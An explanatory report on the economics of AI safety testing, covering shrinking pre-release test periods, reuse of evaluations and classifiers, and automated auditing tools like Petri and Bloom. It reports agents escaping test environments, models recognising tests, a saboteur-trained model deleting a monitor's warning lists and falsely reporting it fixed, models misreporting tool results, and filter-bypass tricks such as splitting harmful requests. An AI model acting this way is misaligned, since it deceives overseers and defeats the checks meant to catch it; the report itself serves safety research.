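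The pauses followed serious incidents and alarming test results, so they may not reflect how the company treats an ordinary release. Despite the pauses, the company released new models often in the autumn. EconoTimes also reports that California sued OpenAI in November over at least 80 incidents in which its agents escaped from test environments.

### Anthropic's delay

Anthropic announced its own delay on 30 November, in an essay by its chief executive, Dario Amodei. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company had put off pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment. Amodei wrote that no security incident had prompted the decision and that Anthropic would wait longer if necessary. The company has also paused some model launches.

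Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Opus 4.7 was Anthropic's flagship for the same length of time. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage. In a comment there, Roger Dearnaley points out that Anthropic is also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to alignment and safety. Staff are probably the largest cost of testing a model, so such a move could matter as much as the delay.

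The delay to pre-training comes long before release, however, and does not in itself give testers more time with a finished model. It probably costs less than holding back a finished model, because researchers can keep improving the methods they will use and the current flagship can keep earning until a rival overtakes it.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that the delay slows the arrival of dangerous AI by a median of only two to three days, though the group thinks this is slightly too low (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). The figure is small because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay. But it measures only the delay in dangerous capabilities, and Anthropic's main aim was to have better security and alignment in place when training began. Six weeks of work on those could be worth much more than two or three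 days of extra time.

Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier before using that model for research on making future models more capable. The AI Futures Project expects this to have a larger effect if the company keeps it up as AI takes over more of the research. In the project's forecasting model, the median delay is about two weeks for the full automation of AI research and about four weeks for the automation of nearly all white-collar work, but the ranges are very wide. The wait gives staff time to examine a model before they use it to develop its successor, which partly addresses Hobbhahn's worry about harm inside the company. It doesn't require Anthropic to test for longer before it sells a model.

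Anthropic had reasons to advertise its caution. The essay appeared less than two weeks after the company's stock market debut and called for laws that would bind its rivals too. Amodei also expects safety work to bring commercial benefits. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic, and writes that other companies then become much more interested in that practice. If this is right, safety work helps a company hire people who will stay through several generations of models, so the benefit continues after any one model stops selling. Amodei also writes that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission, but outsiders can't easily check this without knowing what the company would otherwise have earned.

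### What could explain the shorter test periods

Comparing GPT-4 with o3 shows roughly how much of the fall in testing time shorter model lifetimes could explain. GPT-4 led Epoch AI's ranking for nearly a year, and OpenAI replaced o3 with GPT-5 after about four months. These are slightly different measures of lifetime, but if testing time had fallen in the same proportion, o3's testers would have had about two months.

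A shorter lifetime alone therefore doesn't explain a test period of a few days. In the simple formula for the best testing time, a higher cost of delay also shortens testing. For this to cut testing from two months to one week, each day of delay would have had to become about eight times as expensive, while safety became worth no more to OpenAI. The company's sales grew enormously between the two releases, so this is possible. But growing sales would then have shortened the tests more than the shorter lifetime did.

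There is better direct evidence for rivalry. The Financial Times' sources named it as OpenAI's motive. *openai says it may adjust its safety requirements* reports that in April 2025 the company changed its safety policy, reserving the right to adjust its safeguards if a competitor released a high-risk model without similar protection, though it promised to keep its own "more protective". Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, also warns that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom and make the risks of AI worse.

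The slowdown in autumn 2026 is compatible with this explanation. Beaumont describes OpenAI's postponement of GPT-6.1 Astra as part of a wider industry push to slow development. A company loses fewer customers by waiting when its rivals are waiting too.

Competition and short model lifetimes are hard to separate, because competition is also the main reason models lose their share of sales so quickly. They are still different pressures, since a company with no close rival would have much less reason to hurry, even if it replaced its own models every few months.

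Outside testers may get only days because developers give them access voluntarily, but that can't explain why Anthropic's own staff were short of time. A shortage of computing power could affect both groups. Faster tools would be the most reassuring explanation, and they must account for some of the change. But if they had saved as much time as was cut from the schedule, Anthropic would not have had to debug its tests in a hurry.

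Better records could help to separate these causes, since each one would leave a different pattern.

| Main cause | What the records would show |
|---|---|
| Shorter lifetimes | Test periods shrink most for products whose models go out of date fastest |
| Rivalry | Test periods shrink when a competitor is about to release a model, however long the developer expects its own model to sell |
| Voluntary access | Outside testers lose time, but the developer's own staff don't |
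| Scarce computing power | Testers wait for machines or make fewer attempts, and the problem eases when new capacity arrives |
| Faster tools | Testing takes fewer days, but testers make as many attempts and find as many faults |

To look for these patterns, researchers would need to know when the developer froze each model's weights, when each group of testers got access, when they finished and when the model went on sale. They would also need to know the number of attempts, the hours experts worked and which tests the developer dropped for lack of time. System cards already give some of this information. Developers could add the dates without giving away much about how they build their models. Researchers would also need each model's revenue, which is more sensitive.

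The testers who spoke to the Financial Times and Axios did not blame their lack of time on lower revenue per model. The rough figures for Anthropic also count against that explanation, because its staff were testing Opus 4.6 under time pressure while each new flagship was bringing in more money than the last. Testers more likely had less time because delaying a release had become expensive.

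## Reusing tests, safeguards and risk assessments from one model to the next

A developer short of testing time can save some by reusing work from an earlier model, including tests, the filters placed around the model, written standards of behaviour and even conclusions about risk. All of these still need some checking for each new model, and most lose value as models improve.

### Test platforms, tasks and results

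The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) made its testing software, Inspect, free for anyone to use in May 2024. Inspect takes a model through a task step by step, scores the result and keeps a log. Its companion library, which Abbas and colleagues help to maintain, has grown from about 70 ready-made tests to more than 200. Apollo Research gave up its own testing software after a three-month trial of Inspect, which already had features that Apollo would have needed months to build. METR runs its evaluations on a platform it built on top of Inspect. AISI has since published a guide to the rest of its set-up, including how to contain untrusted code and control spending on models. In AISI's experience, every team attempting serious testing has had to develop these parts from scratch.

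The software needs few changes for a new model, but the tests need more care. Abbas and colleagues point out that the best way to prompt varies between models, and that there are far too many possible prompts to try them all. A fixed prompt may therefore bring out the full ability of one model and only part of another's. A developer that wants to measure everything its new model can do has to search for good prompts again.

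Old scoring rules can also fail on a new model. Anthropic tests whether a model can design DNA fragments that get past the screening at companies that make DNA to order. Claude Opus 4.8, released in May 2026, succeeded for seven of ten pathogens, while Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model, succeeded for none. Anthropic believes that Mythos Preview took a reasonable approach and that the automatic scoring wrongly penalised it. The mistake was easy to notice because the weaker model scored higher. Staff might have accepted a wrong result that matched their expectations.

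Organisations can share results as well as tests. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* describes how an AI company, a university group, an auditor and a journalist may each pay to run much the same tests on the same models. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) offers a common format for results, programs that convert logs from Inspect and other popular systems, and a public database. By May 2026 the database covered 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks. Rerunning those tests would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, by a conservative estimate that excludes the extra cost of agent evaluations and repeated runs.

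Developers still have to test a new model even with the database, because nobody has results for that model yet. The database mainly helps outsiders avoid repeating one another's work, and gives the developer older scores for comparison. Those scores can mislead. Testers using different software have reported scores of both 63.7 and 48.8 for the same model on the same benchmark. In 98 percent of the database's entries, nobody recorded which service ran the model. Batzner and colleagues also reran fourteen benchmarks on three models. On one benchmark, the software picked different questions from the original run, so they could not compare the scores.

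Old results can also help a developer shorten a test. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* describes how researchers cut a general-knowledge test from 14,000 questions to 100 with an error of about 2 percent. They used a statistical model of earlier results to pick questions that could represent the rest. Agent evaluations are harder to shorten. One method keeps only the tasks that earlier agents passed 30 to 70 percent of the time, which reduces the cost by a factor of 2 to 3.5. This works well for ranking models, but it drops the hardest tasks, which safety testers need to find out whether a new model can do something dangerous that earlier models could not.

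### Safeguards outside the model

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are filters that check conversations for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic trains them on example conversations, which it generates from written rules about what is allowed. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the first version cut the success rate of attacks from 86 percent to 4.4 percent but added 23.7 percent to the computing cost of running the model. The newer version adds about 1 percent.

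Sevilla and colleagues estimated that OpenAI spent $4 billion on computing power to run its models while GPT-5 was its flagship. Filters like the first version would have added about $950 million to that bill, and filters like the newer one about $40 million. The $950 million is far more than the $60 million assumed earlier for GPT-5's safety work, though it would have been a running cost.

In the newer version, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a probe scores each conversation. The probe is a simple formula applied to the guarded model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it writes. The model computes these anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. It sends about 5.5 percent of conversations to a second filter, a separate model that Anthropic trained from Claude Haiku 4.5. The system then combines the two scores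 to decide whether to block the answer.

Anthropic can reuse the rules, the example conversations and the second filter for another model. The probe is harder to reuse, because a different model's activations follow different patterns. Anthropic experimented with probes on Claude Sonnet 4, but the probe that guards Sonnet 4.5 uses that model's own activations. Fitting a new probe is probably cheap, because using more than about a quarter of the example conversations didn't improve the probe. Anthropic cut the running cost partly by tying the filter to one model, which adds a small fixed cost for each generation.

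It is less clear how well the protection itself carries over. Cunningham and colleagues argue that the strength of the filter matters much more than the model it guards. Anthropic's tests of Opus 4.8 suggest that the model matters too. Without safeguards, Opus 4.8 reproduced 78.8 percent of the known software flaws in a hacking benchmark, compared with 73.1 percent for its predecessor, Opus 4.7. With Anthropic's cyber safeguards on, Opus 4.8 reproduced 1.0 percent and Opus 4.7 reproduced 7.1 percent. Anthropic could not have known without testing that the safeguarded result would be better for the newer model.

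Filters also lose value as attackers learn. Further red-teaming of the first version found two new kinds of attack. Some attackers split a harmful request into innocent-looking pieces, for example scattered through a computer program, and had the model put them together. Others told the model to disguise its answer, for instance by calling dangerous chemicals "food flavorings". The newer version checks each answer together with the question, which makes both tricks harder. Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking it and found one serious weakness. At the $100 to $300 an hour assumed earlier for experts, repeating that effort for another model would cost about $170,000 to $520,000.

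### Written standards and training data

In January 2026, Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude, which explains how the company wants its models to behave and why. It is separate from the rules for the filters. Anthropic says the goal of Opus 4.8's post-training is for the model to have the values in this document, and it tests how closely the model follows them. Staff therefore don't have to write a new standard to train or test each model.

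Anthropic still has to train each model to meet the constitution, and the results vary. Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 both came out after the constitution, and Opus 4.8 did better on most measures of alignment. But it was somewhat easier to hijack in several settings through prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file that the model reads.

Mistakes can also affect a single training run. During the training of Opus 4.8, technical errors exposed the model's written reasoning to the training process in about 0.1 percent of episodes. Anthropic tries to avoid this because a model could learn to write reasoning that looks good but no longer reflects what it will do. Anthropic had made similar errors with some earlier models. Opus 4.8 also speculated more than its predecessors about how graders would score its answers. A good constitution can't prevent problems like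 these, so staff have to look for them after each run.

A developer can save more by reusing training data. Leike said OpenAI could get a model ready for release in three months instead of nine partly because it reused data and code. But examples written for old rules train a model to follow those rules, so Anthropic presumably had to revise or discard some of its examples when it replaced its earlier list of principles with the new constitution.

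### Inferring that a weaker model is safe enough

The largest potential saving comes from reusing a conclusion about risk. Anthropic did this with Opus 4.8, which was less capable than Mythos Preview. Its policy requires a new public analysis only if a model is "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already analysed, and some legal rules make a similar allowance. In steps, the inference runs like this:

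1. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview its full set of biology tests, including uplift trials and expert red-teaming, and judged that the model fell below the thresholds for novel biological weapons and for automating AI research.
2. Opus 4.8 is less capable than Mythos Preview. On Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index, it scored 155.5 and Mythos Preview scored 158.3.
3. A less capable model can't give an attacker or a researcher more help than a more capable one.
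4. Opus 4.8 is therefore below both thresholds too.

For AI research, Anthropic wrote that its earlier conclusions "carry over directly" to Opus 4.8. Its biology tests on the model were all automated, with no uplift trials or expert red-teaming. It did not survey its staff again, and it used 11 tests instead of the usual 25 to place the model on the index. For Opus 4.6, uplift trials and expert red-teaming cost roughly $0.3 million to $1.3 million by the earlier estimate. The time saved was probably worth more than the money, because Opus 4.8 came out 42 days after Opus 4.7. Anthropic still repeated most of the other work, and the system card has nearly 250 pages, more than the one for Opus 4.6.

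A single index makes the second step look stronger than it is, because a model can be less capable overall but better at one dangerous task. Apart from the DNA test, Opus 4.8 beat Mythos Preview at predicting how well a set of RNA sequences would perform. Anthropic then added a measure covering only the top 5 percent of sequences, because a real designer would build only the best ones, and Opus 4.8 did worse on it. The reasoning makes sense, but Anthropic added the measure to explain an awkward result, so it is weaker evidence than a measure chosen in advance.

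Any mistake in the assessment of Mythos Preview also carries over to the assessment of Opus 4.8. Anthropic was unsure how much Mythos Preview could speed up the work of people who know how to develop such weapons, and it repeated that doubt for Opus 4.8. Between the two assessments, it also reworded the threshold for novel weapons. It regards the new wording as a clarification and believes its old arguments still apply. A more substantial change would have required it to reconsider them.

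Even if all four steps hold, they cover only what the model can do. A less capable model may be more prone to deceive its users or act recklessly. Anthropic assessed Opus 4.8's behaviour afresh instead of relying on the inference. It found the model broadly similar to Mythos Preview, which it considered its best-aligned model, but a ranking of ability could not have shown this.

The number of users also matters. Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview but released Opus 4.8 to the general public, so it considered two dangers that its assessment of Mythos Preview had left out: the model might sabotage research at another AI developer or distort decisions inside a government. Anthropic judged that neither raised the overall risk significantly. It based this judgment partly on "a few very lightweight assessments" and acknowledged that it can monitor customers much less closely than its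 own staff. Wider access also gives attackers more chances to get around the filters, so a weaker model with many users could do more total harm than a stronger model with few.

A developer can use this inference only if it has already assessed a stronger model. One set of human trials can therefore cover several releases if a company tests its strongest model first and then sells weaker ones, but not if each new model is more capable than the last.

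OpenAI also saves work by adding short appendices to an existing system card. In September 2026, it added two to its card for GPT-6 Astra. One covers two other models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and the other covers "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra. Astra's ability tests should mostly still apply to dots, but dots have more opportunities to act because they are always on, so their behaviour needs new tests. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI published a card with the preview and planned to update it for the general release.

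Adding an appendix to a model's main card saves writing, but it doesn't by itself justify carrying over an old conclusion. Anthropic set out its reasoning for carrying conclusions from Mythos Preview to Opus 4.8, so outsiders can challenge each step. Readers of an appendix need to know which conclusions come from new tests and which come from the main card. Updating the tests also creates extra work on older models. For example, OpenAI revised some of its alignment tests in September and also ran Astra on the new versions.

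### Why tests lose value

A test saturates when models score too high for it to separate safe levels of ability from dangerous ones. Anthropic's AI research tasks saturated in February 2026 with Opus 4.6, which roughly reached the scores below which the company had decided in advance that it could rule out danger.

By May, Anthropic had stopped reporting these tasks. For Opus 4.8 it relied mainly on its staff's experience with the model, and it published five examples of the model's poor work from about 5,600 sessions. In one, the model repeatedly claimed to be monitoring changes to some code when it was not. Readers learn more about real work from these examples than from a benchmark score, but staff have to collect new ones for every model. A cost that had been shared across models therefore became a fixed cost for each generation once the tasks were saturated.

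Anthropic also dropped Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, and added two harder tests. It did not replace every saturated test. Opus 4.8 scored 0.47 on a set of virology questions on which human experts averaged 0.22, so Anthropic can no longer use those questions to show that a model lacks expert knowledge. It gave a harder version low priority because it already applies its filters against known biological weapons to its leading models by default. A developer can avoid the cost of testing for a dangerous capability by assuming that the model has it, as long as the developer is willing to pay for the safeguards.

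Test questions also leak into training data, and a model may then remember the answers instead of working them out. Abbas and colleagues call this a persistent problem and note that researchers have no standard way to share secret tests safely. For Opus 4.8, Anthropic used two biology tests with unpublished data from the company Dyno Therapeutics. Keeping a test secret makes it last longer but prevents others from using or checking it. Others can use and check the tests in public libraries, but those tests don't last as long, and a results database that stores the questions and answers could make leaks worse.

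Models are also getting better at recognising tests. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models 746 records of models at work, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked them to identify the tests. Each model's score is how often it would rate a random test record as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing gives 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest model in each company's family did best, and Google's scores rose from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.87 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The trend for Anthropic is less clear because its models in the study also differed in size.

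A model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about it otherwise, or may not change its behaviour. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues, who found that models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were being tested. Anthropic adjusted Opus 4.8's internal activations to make tests seem more real to it and saw modest increases in deception and in cooperation with misuse, but none in power-seeking. The effect on behaviour therefore seems small so far, but a model's awareness of tests can still keep testers from reaching a conclusion. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that did the work of testing a leading model but declined to give a verdict on its alignment because the model so often said it was being tested.

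Li and colleagues built a tool that works with any test that runs on Inspect, so a developer can use it to find tests that have become too easy for models to recognize. The tool needs adjusting for each model, because questions that reveal one model's ability to spot tests can do little better than chance with another. The researchers therefore chose a separate set of questions for each model. Anthropic has also begun to build tests from records of its staff's real work with Claude. Opus 4.8 could not reliably tell these tests from real use, but Anthropic will probably have to keep collecting new records as the work changes.

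### How long a test lasts

If a developer spends $3 million to build a set of tests and $0.5 million to run it on each model, the cost per model depends heavily on how many model generations the tests stay useful for.

| The tests last | Building cost per model | Running cost per model | Total per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three generations | $1 million | $0.5 million | $1.5 million |
| Two generations | $1.5 million | $0.5 million | $2 million |
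| One generation | $3 million | $0.5 million | $3.5 million |

A developer that used to build new tests for every model would save 57 percent by using the same tests for three generations. If model lifetimes halve and monthly revenue stays the same, it needs to save 50 percent, so three generations would be enough. Using the tests for only two generations would save 43 percent, which isn't quite enough.

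Faster releases don't necessarily make tests go out of date sooner. Suppose models improve at a steady pace and the tests stay useful for 18 months. A developer that releases a model every six months can use them for three models. If it releases one every three months, it can use them for six, and the cost of building them falls from $1 million to $0.5 million per model. The developer still spends $2 million a year on building tests, but the yearly cost of running them doubles from $1 million to $2 million. If the faster releases also bring faster progress, however, the tests may last only nine months. They then cover three models again, and the developer has to spend $4 million a year on building tests.

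## Automating evaluation, red-teaming and safety training

Developers can use other AI models to do much of the safety work they can't reuse. Models now simulate users in safety tests, grade the answers, write new tests, search for successful attacks and supply part of the feedback for safety training. These tasks have become much quicker, but a whole assessment speeds up far less because people still do the slowest parts.

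### One audit from start to finish

In October 2025, Anthropic released Petri, a free tool for testing how a model behaves in long conversations. Anthropic has used it to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. It has since handed development to Meridian Labs, a non-profit that builds evaluation software, to keep the tool independent of any AI company. An audit, as Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* describes it, runs like this:

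1. A person writes a scenario, often only a paragraph long. One built-in scenario tests whether a model flatters a user who is having a manic episode.
2. An "auditor" model turns the paragraph into a situation. It invents the user, writes the standing instructions that a business would give its chatbot, and makes up any tools the scenario needs, such as an email account.
3. The tested model responds, and the conversation continues for up to 30 turns. When the tested model uses a tool, the auditor writes the result. The auditor can also go back to an earlier point and try a different approach.
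4. A "judge" model reads the transcript and scores it from 1 to 10 on up to 38 qualities, such as deception or flattery, citing the messages that support each score.
5. People read the transcripts with the most worrying scores.

Before Petri, researchers had to build a simulated setting, run the model, read the transcripts and combine the results themselves. Anthropic says that with Petri, a researcher can test an idea about a model's behaviour with a few minutes of hands-on work.

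For Opus 4.6, Anthropic used a larger private version and ran about 770 scenarios three times each, which produced roughly 2,400 transcripts and 100,000 queries to the model. Researchers spent many days thinking up the scenarios but can reuse most of them. At ten minutes a transcript, one person would need 400 hours, or ten working weeks, to read the results.

Meridian Labs says a full run of the 170 or so public scenarios takes a few hours, and describes the cost only as "non-trivial". The Opus 4.6 audit would cost roughly $20,000 at the list price of Fable 5.2. This estimate assumes that the auditor made one call for each of the 100,000 queries to the tested model, for 200,000 calls in all, and that each call read 10,000 tokens and wrote 500, at a cost of about 10 cents. Grading would add perhaps $1,000. Anthropic's real cost was probably lower, since it runs its own models.

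### What two hours of human reading added

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested whether this kind of audit would expose a model working against Anthropic. They prepared five versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and trained three of them to sabotage the company's work, for example by deleting data. They then ran a standard audit with about 700 scenarios and 2,100 transcripts. Bowman, who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits, had two hours to identify the saboteurs and classified all five models correctly.

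The automated report and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The judge had nearly always flagged sabotage in individual transcripts, but the software's summary of thousands of transcripts lost that evidence because all five models also misbehaved in more ordinary ways. Bowman found the sabotage by reading the highest-scoring transcripts. Automation had cut the human work from weeks to hours, but the audit would have failed without those hours.

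The test was harder than a real audit in one respect, because the two harmless models in the experiment misbehave much more than normal Claude models do. Next to a normal model, all three saboteurs would have stood out on scores alone. But the test was easier in a more important respect, because the researchers had not trained the saboteurs to hide. The result is therefore weak evidence about a model that behaves well whenever it suspects a test.

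### Writing new tests

Petri explores a wide range of behaviour. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes a companion tool that measures one behaviour in depth. A researcher describes the behaviour, and a model analyses what it involves and how it might appear. The model then generates scenarios, another model plays them out with the tested model, and a judge scores the results and writes a report.

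Gupta and colleagues used Bloom to build tests of four behaviours, including self-preservation and encouraging users' delusions, and ran them on 16 models in 19,200 conversations. Designing and generating the tests took a few days.

A check on Bloom's scores used ten unusual habits, such as flattery. It compared models instructed to adopt a habit with the same models without the instruction. Bloom distinguished the two for nine habits. The exception was self-promotion, which the ordinary model did just as much. The scores also depended on which model ran the conversations. One habit was to become more and more cheerful as a conversation went on. The model with this habit scored about six points higher than the ordinary one when other models ran the conversations, but only about one point higher when GPT-5 did.

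In the earlier calculation, building a set of tests for $3 million and using it for three generations brought the cost to $1.5 million per model, including $0.5 million to run the tests. If automation cut the building cost to a tenth, the developer could write new tests for every model at a total cost of $0.8 million each. It would also worry less about old questions leaking into training data.

That saving applies mainly to tests of behaviour. Bloom can't reliably judge whether a program works or a difficult calculation is correct, and it simulates tools instead of using real ones. Tests of hacking or biology skills need reliable grading and real tools, and they are among the most expensive to build.

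### How well models grade

Gupta and colleagues also scored 40 transcripts by hand and compared their scores with those of 11 models. The best grader, Claude Opus 4.1, had a rank correlation with the human scores of 0.86, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The worst, an open model from OpenAI, had a correlation of 0.23, according to Anthropic's announcement of the tool. The comparison favours Claude models somewhat, because the researchers had refined the grading instructions by looking at Claude's mistakes. Still, a developer that chooses its grader carelessly could get nearly useless scores.

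*AUTORISE* (Gautam, Bahramali and Atluri, 2026) used a larger sample of 1,100 answers that people had already labelled as harmful or harmless. A panel of three models from different companies voted on each answer and agreed with the human label 89.6 percent of the time on average, but missed about 14 percent of the harmful answers. With an earlier set of instructions, the same panel agreed only 71.2 percent of the time, because it counted answers that merely discussed a harmful subject as harmful. A developer therefore needs some human labels whenever it changes the grader or its instructions.

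Expert work is harder to grade. In *PentestJudge* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2025), security experts and model graders answered the same yes-or-no questions about an AI agent's attempts to break into a practice computer network, such as whether the agent had stayed within the permitted targets. The attempts averaged 138 actions each. The best model had an F1 score of 0.83, where 1 is perfect. F1 combines the share of a grader's "yes" answers that were right with the share of the correct "yes" answers that it found. Experts of similar skill always agreed with one another, so the best model was clearly worse than a second expert.

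Caldwell and colleagues consider human grading infeasible at scale because attempts are long and few people have the skills to grade them. They also found that cheaper, weaker models could grade the work of stronger ones. If that holds for other tasks, grading costs don't have to rise as fast as the cost of the models being tested.

### Red-teaming for $116

Gautam and colleagues built a system that uses a coding agent to improve a program that attacks other models. The agent changes the program, scores the attacks, and keeps the change if the score goes up. A full run took about 15 hours, cost $116, and produced two sets of 200 test prompts. Against models the researchers had not used during development, one set succeeded 17 percentage points more often than the best existing set.

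At the expert rates assumed earlier, $116 buys at most about an hour of work, while the red-teaming of Anthropic's newer filters took more than 1,700 hours. Old attacks often fail on a new generation of models, as the Gemma experiments showed, so developers of short-lived models need to search for new attacks more often. A developer can afford to repeat a $116 search for every release, and even for every snapshot.

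Automated and expert red-teaming do different jobs, however. The automated system looked for harmful answers in broad categories such as hate speech and privacy, and other models decided whether it had found any. A virologist can judge whether an answer about a pathogen would really help someone cause harm. Cheap automated searches could free experts from routine attacks, but they don't lower the cost of a specialist's assessment.

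### Training on feedback from models

In the older method of safety training, people choose the better of two answers, and training then rewards answers like those they chose. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a model makes the choice instead, usually by following written principles. Anthropic used both methods for Opus 4.6.

If a worker earns $20 an hour and takes three minutes to compare two answers, each comparison costs $1. A model that reads 2,000 tokens and writes 100 to make the same comparison costs about 2 cents at Fable 5.2's list price. For 100,000 comparisons, the cost falls from $100,000 to about $2,000. These figures are illustrative and exclude the computing power for training, which the developer pays for either way.

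Models can also review another model's training. Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 4.5 summarise several hundred thousand transcripts from the training of Opus 4.6 and rate how surprising or worrying each summary was. A person spending one minute on each transcript would need 5,000 hours to review 300,000 of them. The review found, among other things, that Opus 4.6 sometimes misreported the results of its tools.

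A grader's mistakes are more serious in training than in testing. A mistake in testing gives the developer a wrong score, which a person may notice later, but when the grader repeats that mistake thousands of times in training, the new model learns it.

### Why ten weeks do not become half a week

Suppose an assessment takes ten weeks, and a developer can automate eight of them and do that part 20 times faster. The eight weeks shrink to 0.4. The other two don't change, so the total is 2.4 weeks, whereas a twentyfold speed-up of everything would have cut it to half a week. In general, if a fraction p of the work becomes s times faster, an assessment that used to take T weeks takes

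T × (1 − p + p/s)

Programmers know this as Amdahl's law. The table applies it to the ten weeks.

| Share of the work automated | Total if that part is 20 times faster | Total if that part takes no time |
|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 5.3 weeks | 5 weeks |
| 80 percent | 2.4 weeks | 2 weeks |
| 95 percent | 1 week | 0.5 weeks |

Once the automated part is fast, speeding it up further saves little time. The developer saves more by automating another task or by having people work in parallel. If the two remaining weeks consist of two one-week jobs for different teams, doing both jobs at the same time could cut the total to 1.4 weeks.

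Even 2.4 weeks is a long time for a model with a short lifetime. It is 40 percent of the 42 days that Opus 4.7 spent as Anthropic's flagship. Automation still helps a lot, because the original ten weeks would have been longer than that whole period. But if the period halved again to 21 days, the assessment would take up 80 percent of it, and faster machines could shorten the assessment by only 0.4 weeks.

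### The work that stays slow

Uplift trials are meant to measure how much a model helps real people, and those people need time to attempt the task however fast the model is. A model could imitate the participants, but the trial would then no longer measure help to real people. Anthropic still included biology evaluations run with people in its assessment of Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 in September 2026.

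Expert judgement may take up a growing share of the work. After Opus 4.6 saturated the automated AI research tasks, Anthropic wrote that future evaluations "may also need to depend more on expert judgments". In the example, if people have to take back one of the eight automated weeks of work because tests are saturated, the total rises from 2.4 weeks to 3.35.

Unexpected results make safety testing hard to schedule. The UK AI Security Institute, which uses Petri for much of its testing for sabotage of AI research, completed its tests of Opus 4.6 in three working days. Apollo Research received its first version of the model on 24 January, less than two weeks before the release, and gave no formal assessment. Because the model's output so often included remarks that it was being tested, Apollo would have needed a long time to develop new experiments.

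Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) rewrote scenarios to make them look less like tests, and several models then took fewer unwanted actions on their own initiative. The likely reason, found by reading the transcripts, was that the opportunities to misbehave had become so inconspicuous that some models missed them. The scores alone might have suggested that the models were safer.

The final decision also needs people who can be held accountable for it. A model can reduce how much they have to read by summarising the evidence, but Treutlein and colleagues' automated audit lost track of two saboteurs at the summary stage.

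### Blind spots that graders share

Petri's judges often come from the same model families as the models they grade, and SiliconANGLE (2025) warned that the judges may inherit the same biases. A version of Opus 4.5 ran and scored the conversations in the audit of its successor, Opus 4.6. Any bad behaviour that both models treat as normal won't affect the score.

Models can also favour themselves. In one test built with Bloom, a model had to choose between options, one of which was connected to itself. Opus 4.5 showed clear favouritism in 43 percent of the scenarios, and most GPT models did in more than half. The scenarios were designed to provoke favouritism, so the rate in ordinary grading is probably lower.

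A developer can reduce the problem by using graders from several companies. For *Petri 2.0*, Anthropic ran 181 scenarios with two different auditors and had models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI score every transcript, which gave 1,086 scores for each tested model. Grading is a small part of an audit's cost, so tripling it is affordable. Meridian Labs' *Running Audits* advises users to compare models graded in the same way and to pay less attention to absolute scores. If a grader is too strict with every model, the difference between two models should still be informative.

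Neither remedy helps with a fault that every grader misses, and even models from rival companies may miss the same faults because they learn from much of the same public text. Developers can look for such faults by planting some, as Treutlein and colleagues did, and by having people read a sample of both low-scoring and high-scoring transcripts.

### Models that influence their own assessment

Treutlein and colleagues note that Claude models write research code, generate training data and help to assess their successors at Anthropic. A model could deliberately weaken those assessments, and Anthropic had already let Opus 4.6 help debug its own tests. In a simulated emergency, an employee asked a model that had been deliberately trained as a saboteur to repair a crashed program that monitored AI systems for misbehaviour. The model deleted the program's lists of warning signs and reported that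 the program was fixed.

A developer's best precaution against sabotage is to give the job to an older model that it knows well. Caldwell and colleagues found that weaker models can grade stronger ones, which makes this more plausible, although they tested only one kind of task. A person can also review any change that a model makes to test software, which takes much less time than writing the software. Neither precaution rules out subtle interference. The evidence that audits catch saboteurs comes from models that didn't try to hide, and Anthropic considers Mythos 5.1 among the most capable models it has tested at completing covert side tasks without detection.

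### Where the saved time goes

A developer that finishes its tests sooner may release the model sooner, depending on how it decides when to stop testing. If it works through a fixed list of tests, automation that makes testing v times faster divides the testing time by v, and the model gets no extra scrutiny.

The earlier formula gives a more hopeful answer. In it, testing for T days had a benefit of a × L × ln(T), and each day of delay cost w. If each day of testing now does the work of v days, the benefit becomes a × L × ln(v × T), which equals a × L × ln(v) + a × L × ln(T). The first term doesn't depend on T, so the best testing time is still a × L / w, and the developer gets v times as much testing done in that time.

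This result depends on the logarithm, and real developers probably fall in between. OpenAI's testers reportedly had only days for o3, and the company pointed to automation. That case looks more like the fixed list. A developer could settle this for its own models by publishing the testing time, the number of attempts and the hours people spent reading results.

### Longer tests can eat the savings

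Automated tests could also come to cost more than the labour they replace. Petri's auditor normally rereads the whole conversation at every turn. If each turn adds the same amount of text, the total it reads over n turns is proportional to n × (n + 1) / 2, so going from 30 turns to 60 almost quadruples the reading. At 138 turns, the average number of actions in Caldwell and colleagues' break-ins, the auditor would read about 21 times as much as at 30. Software can reduce the cost by shortening the history or storing parts of it, but the auditor may then lose details.

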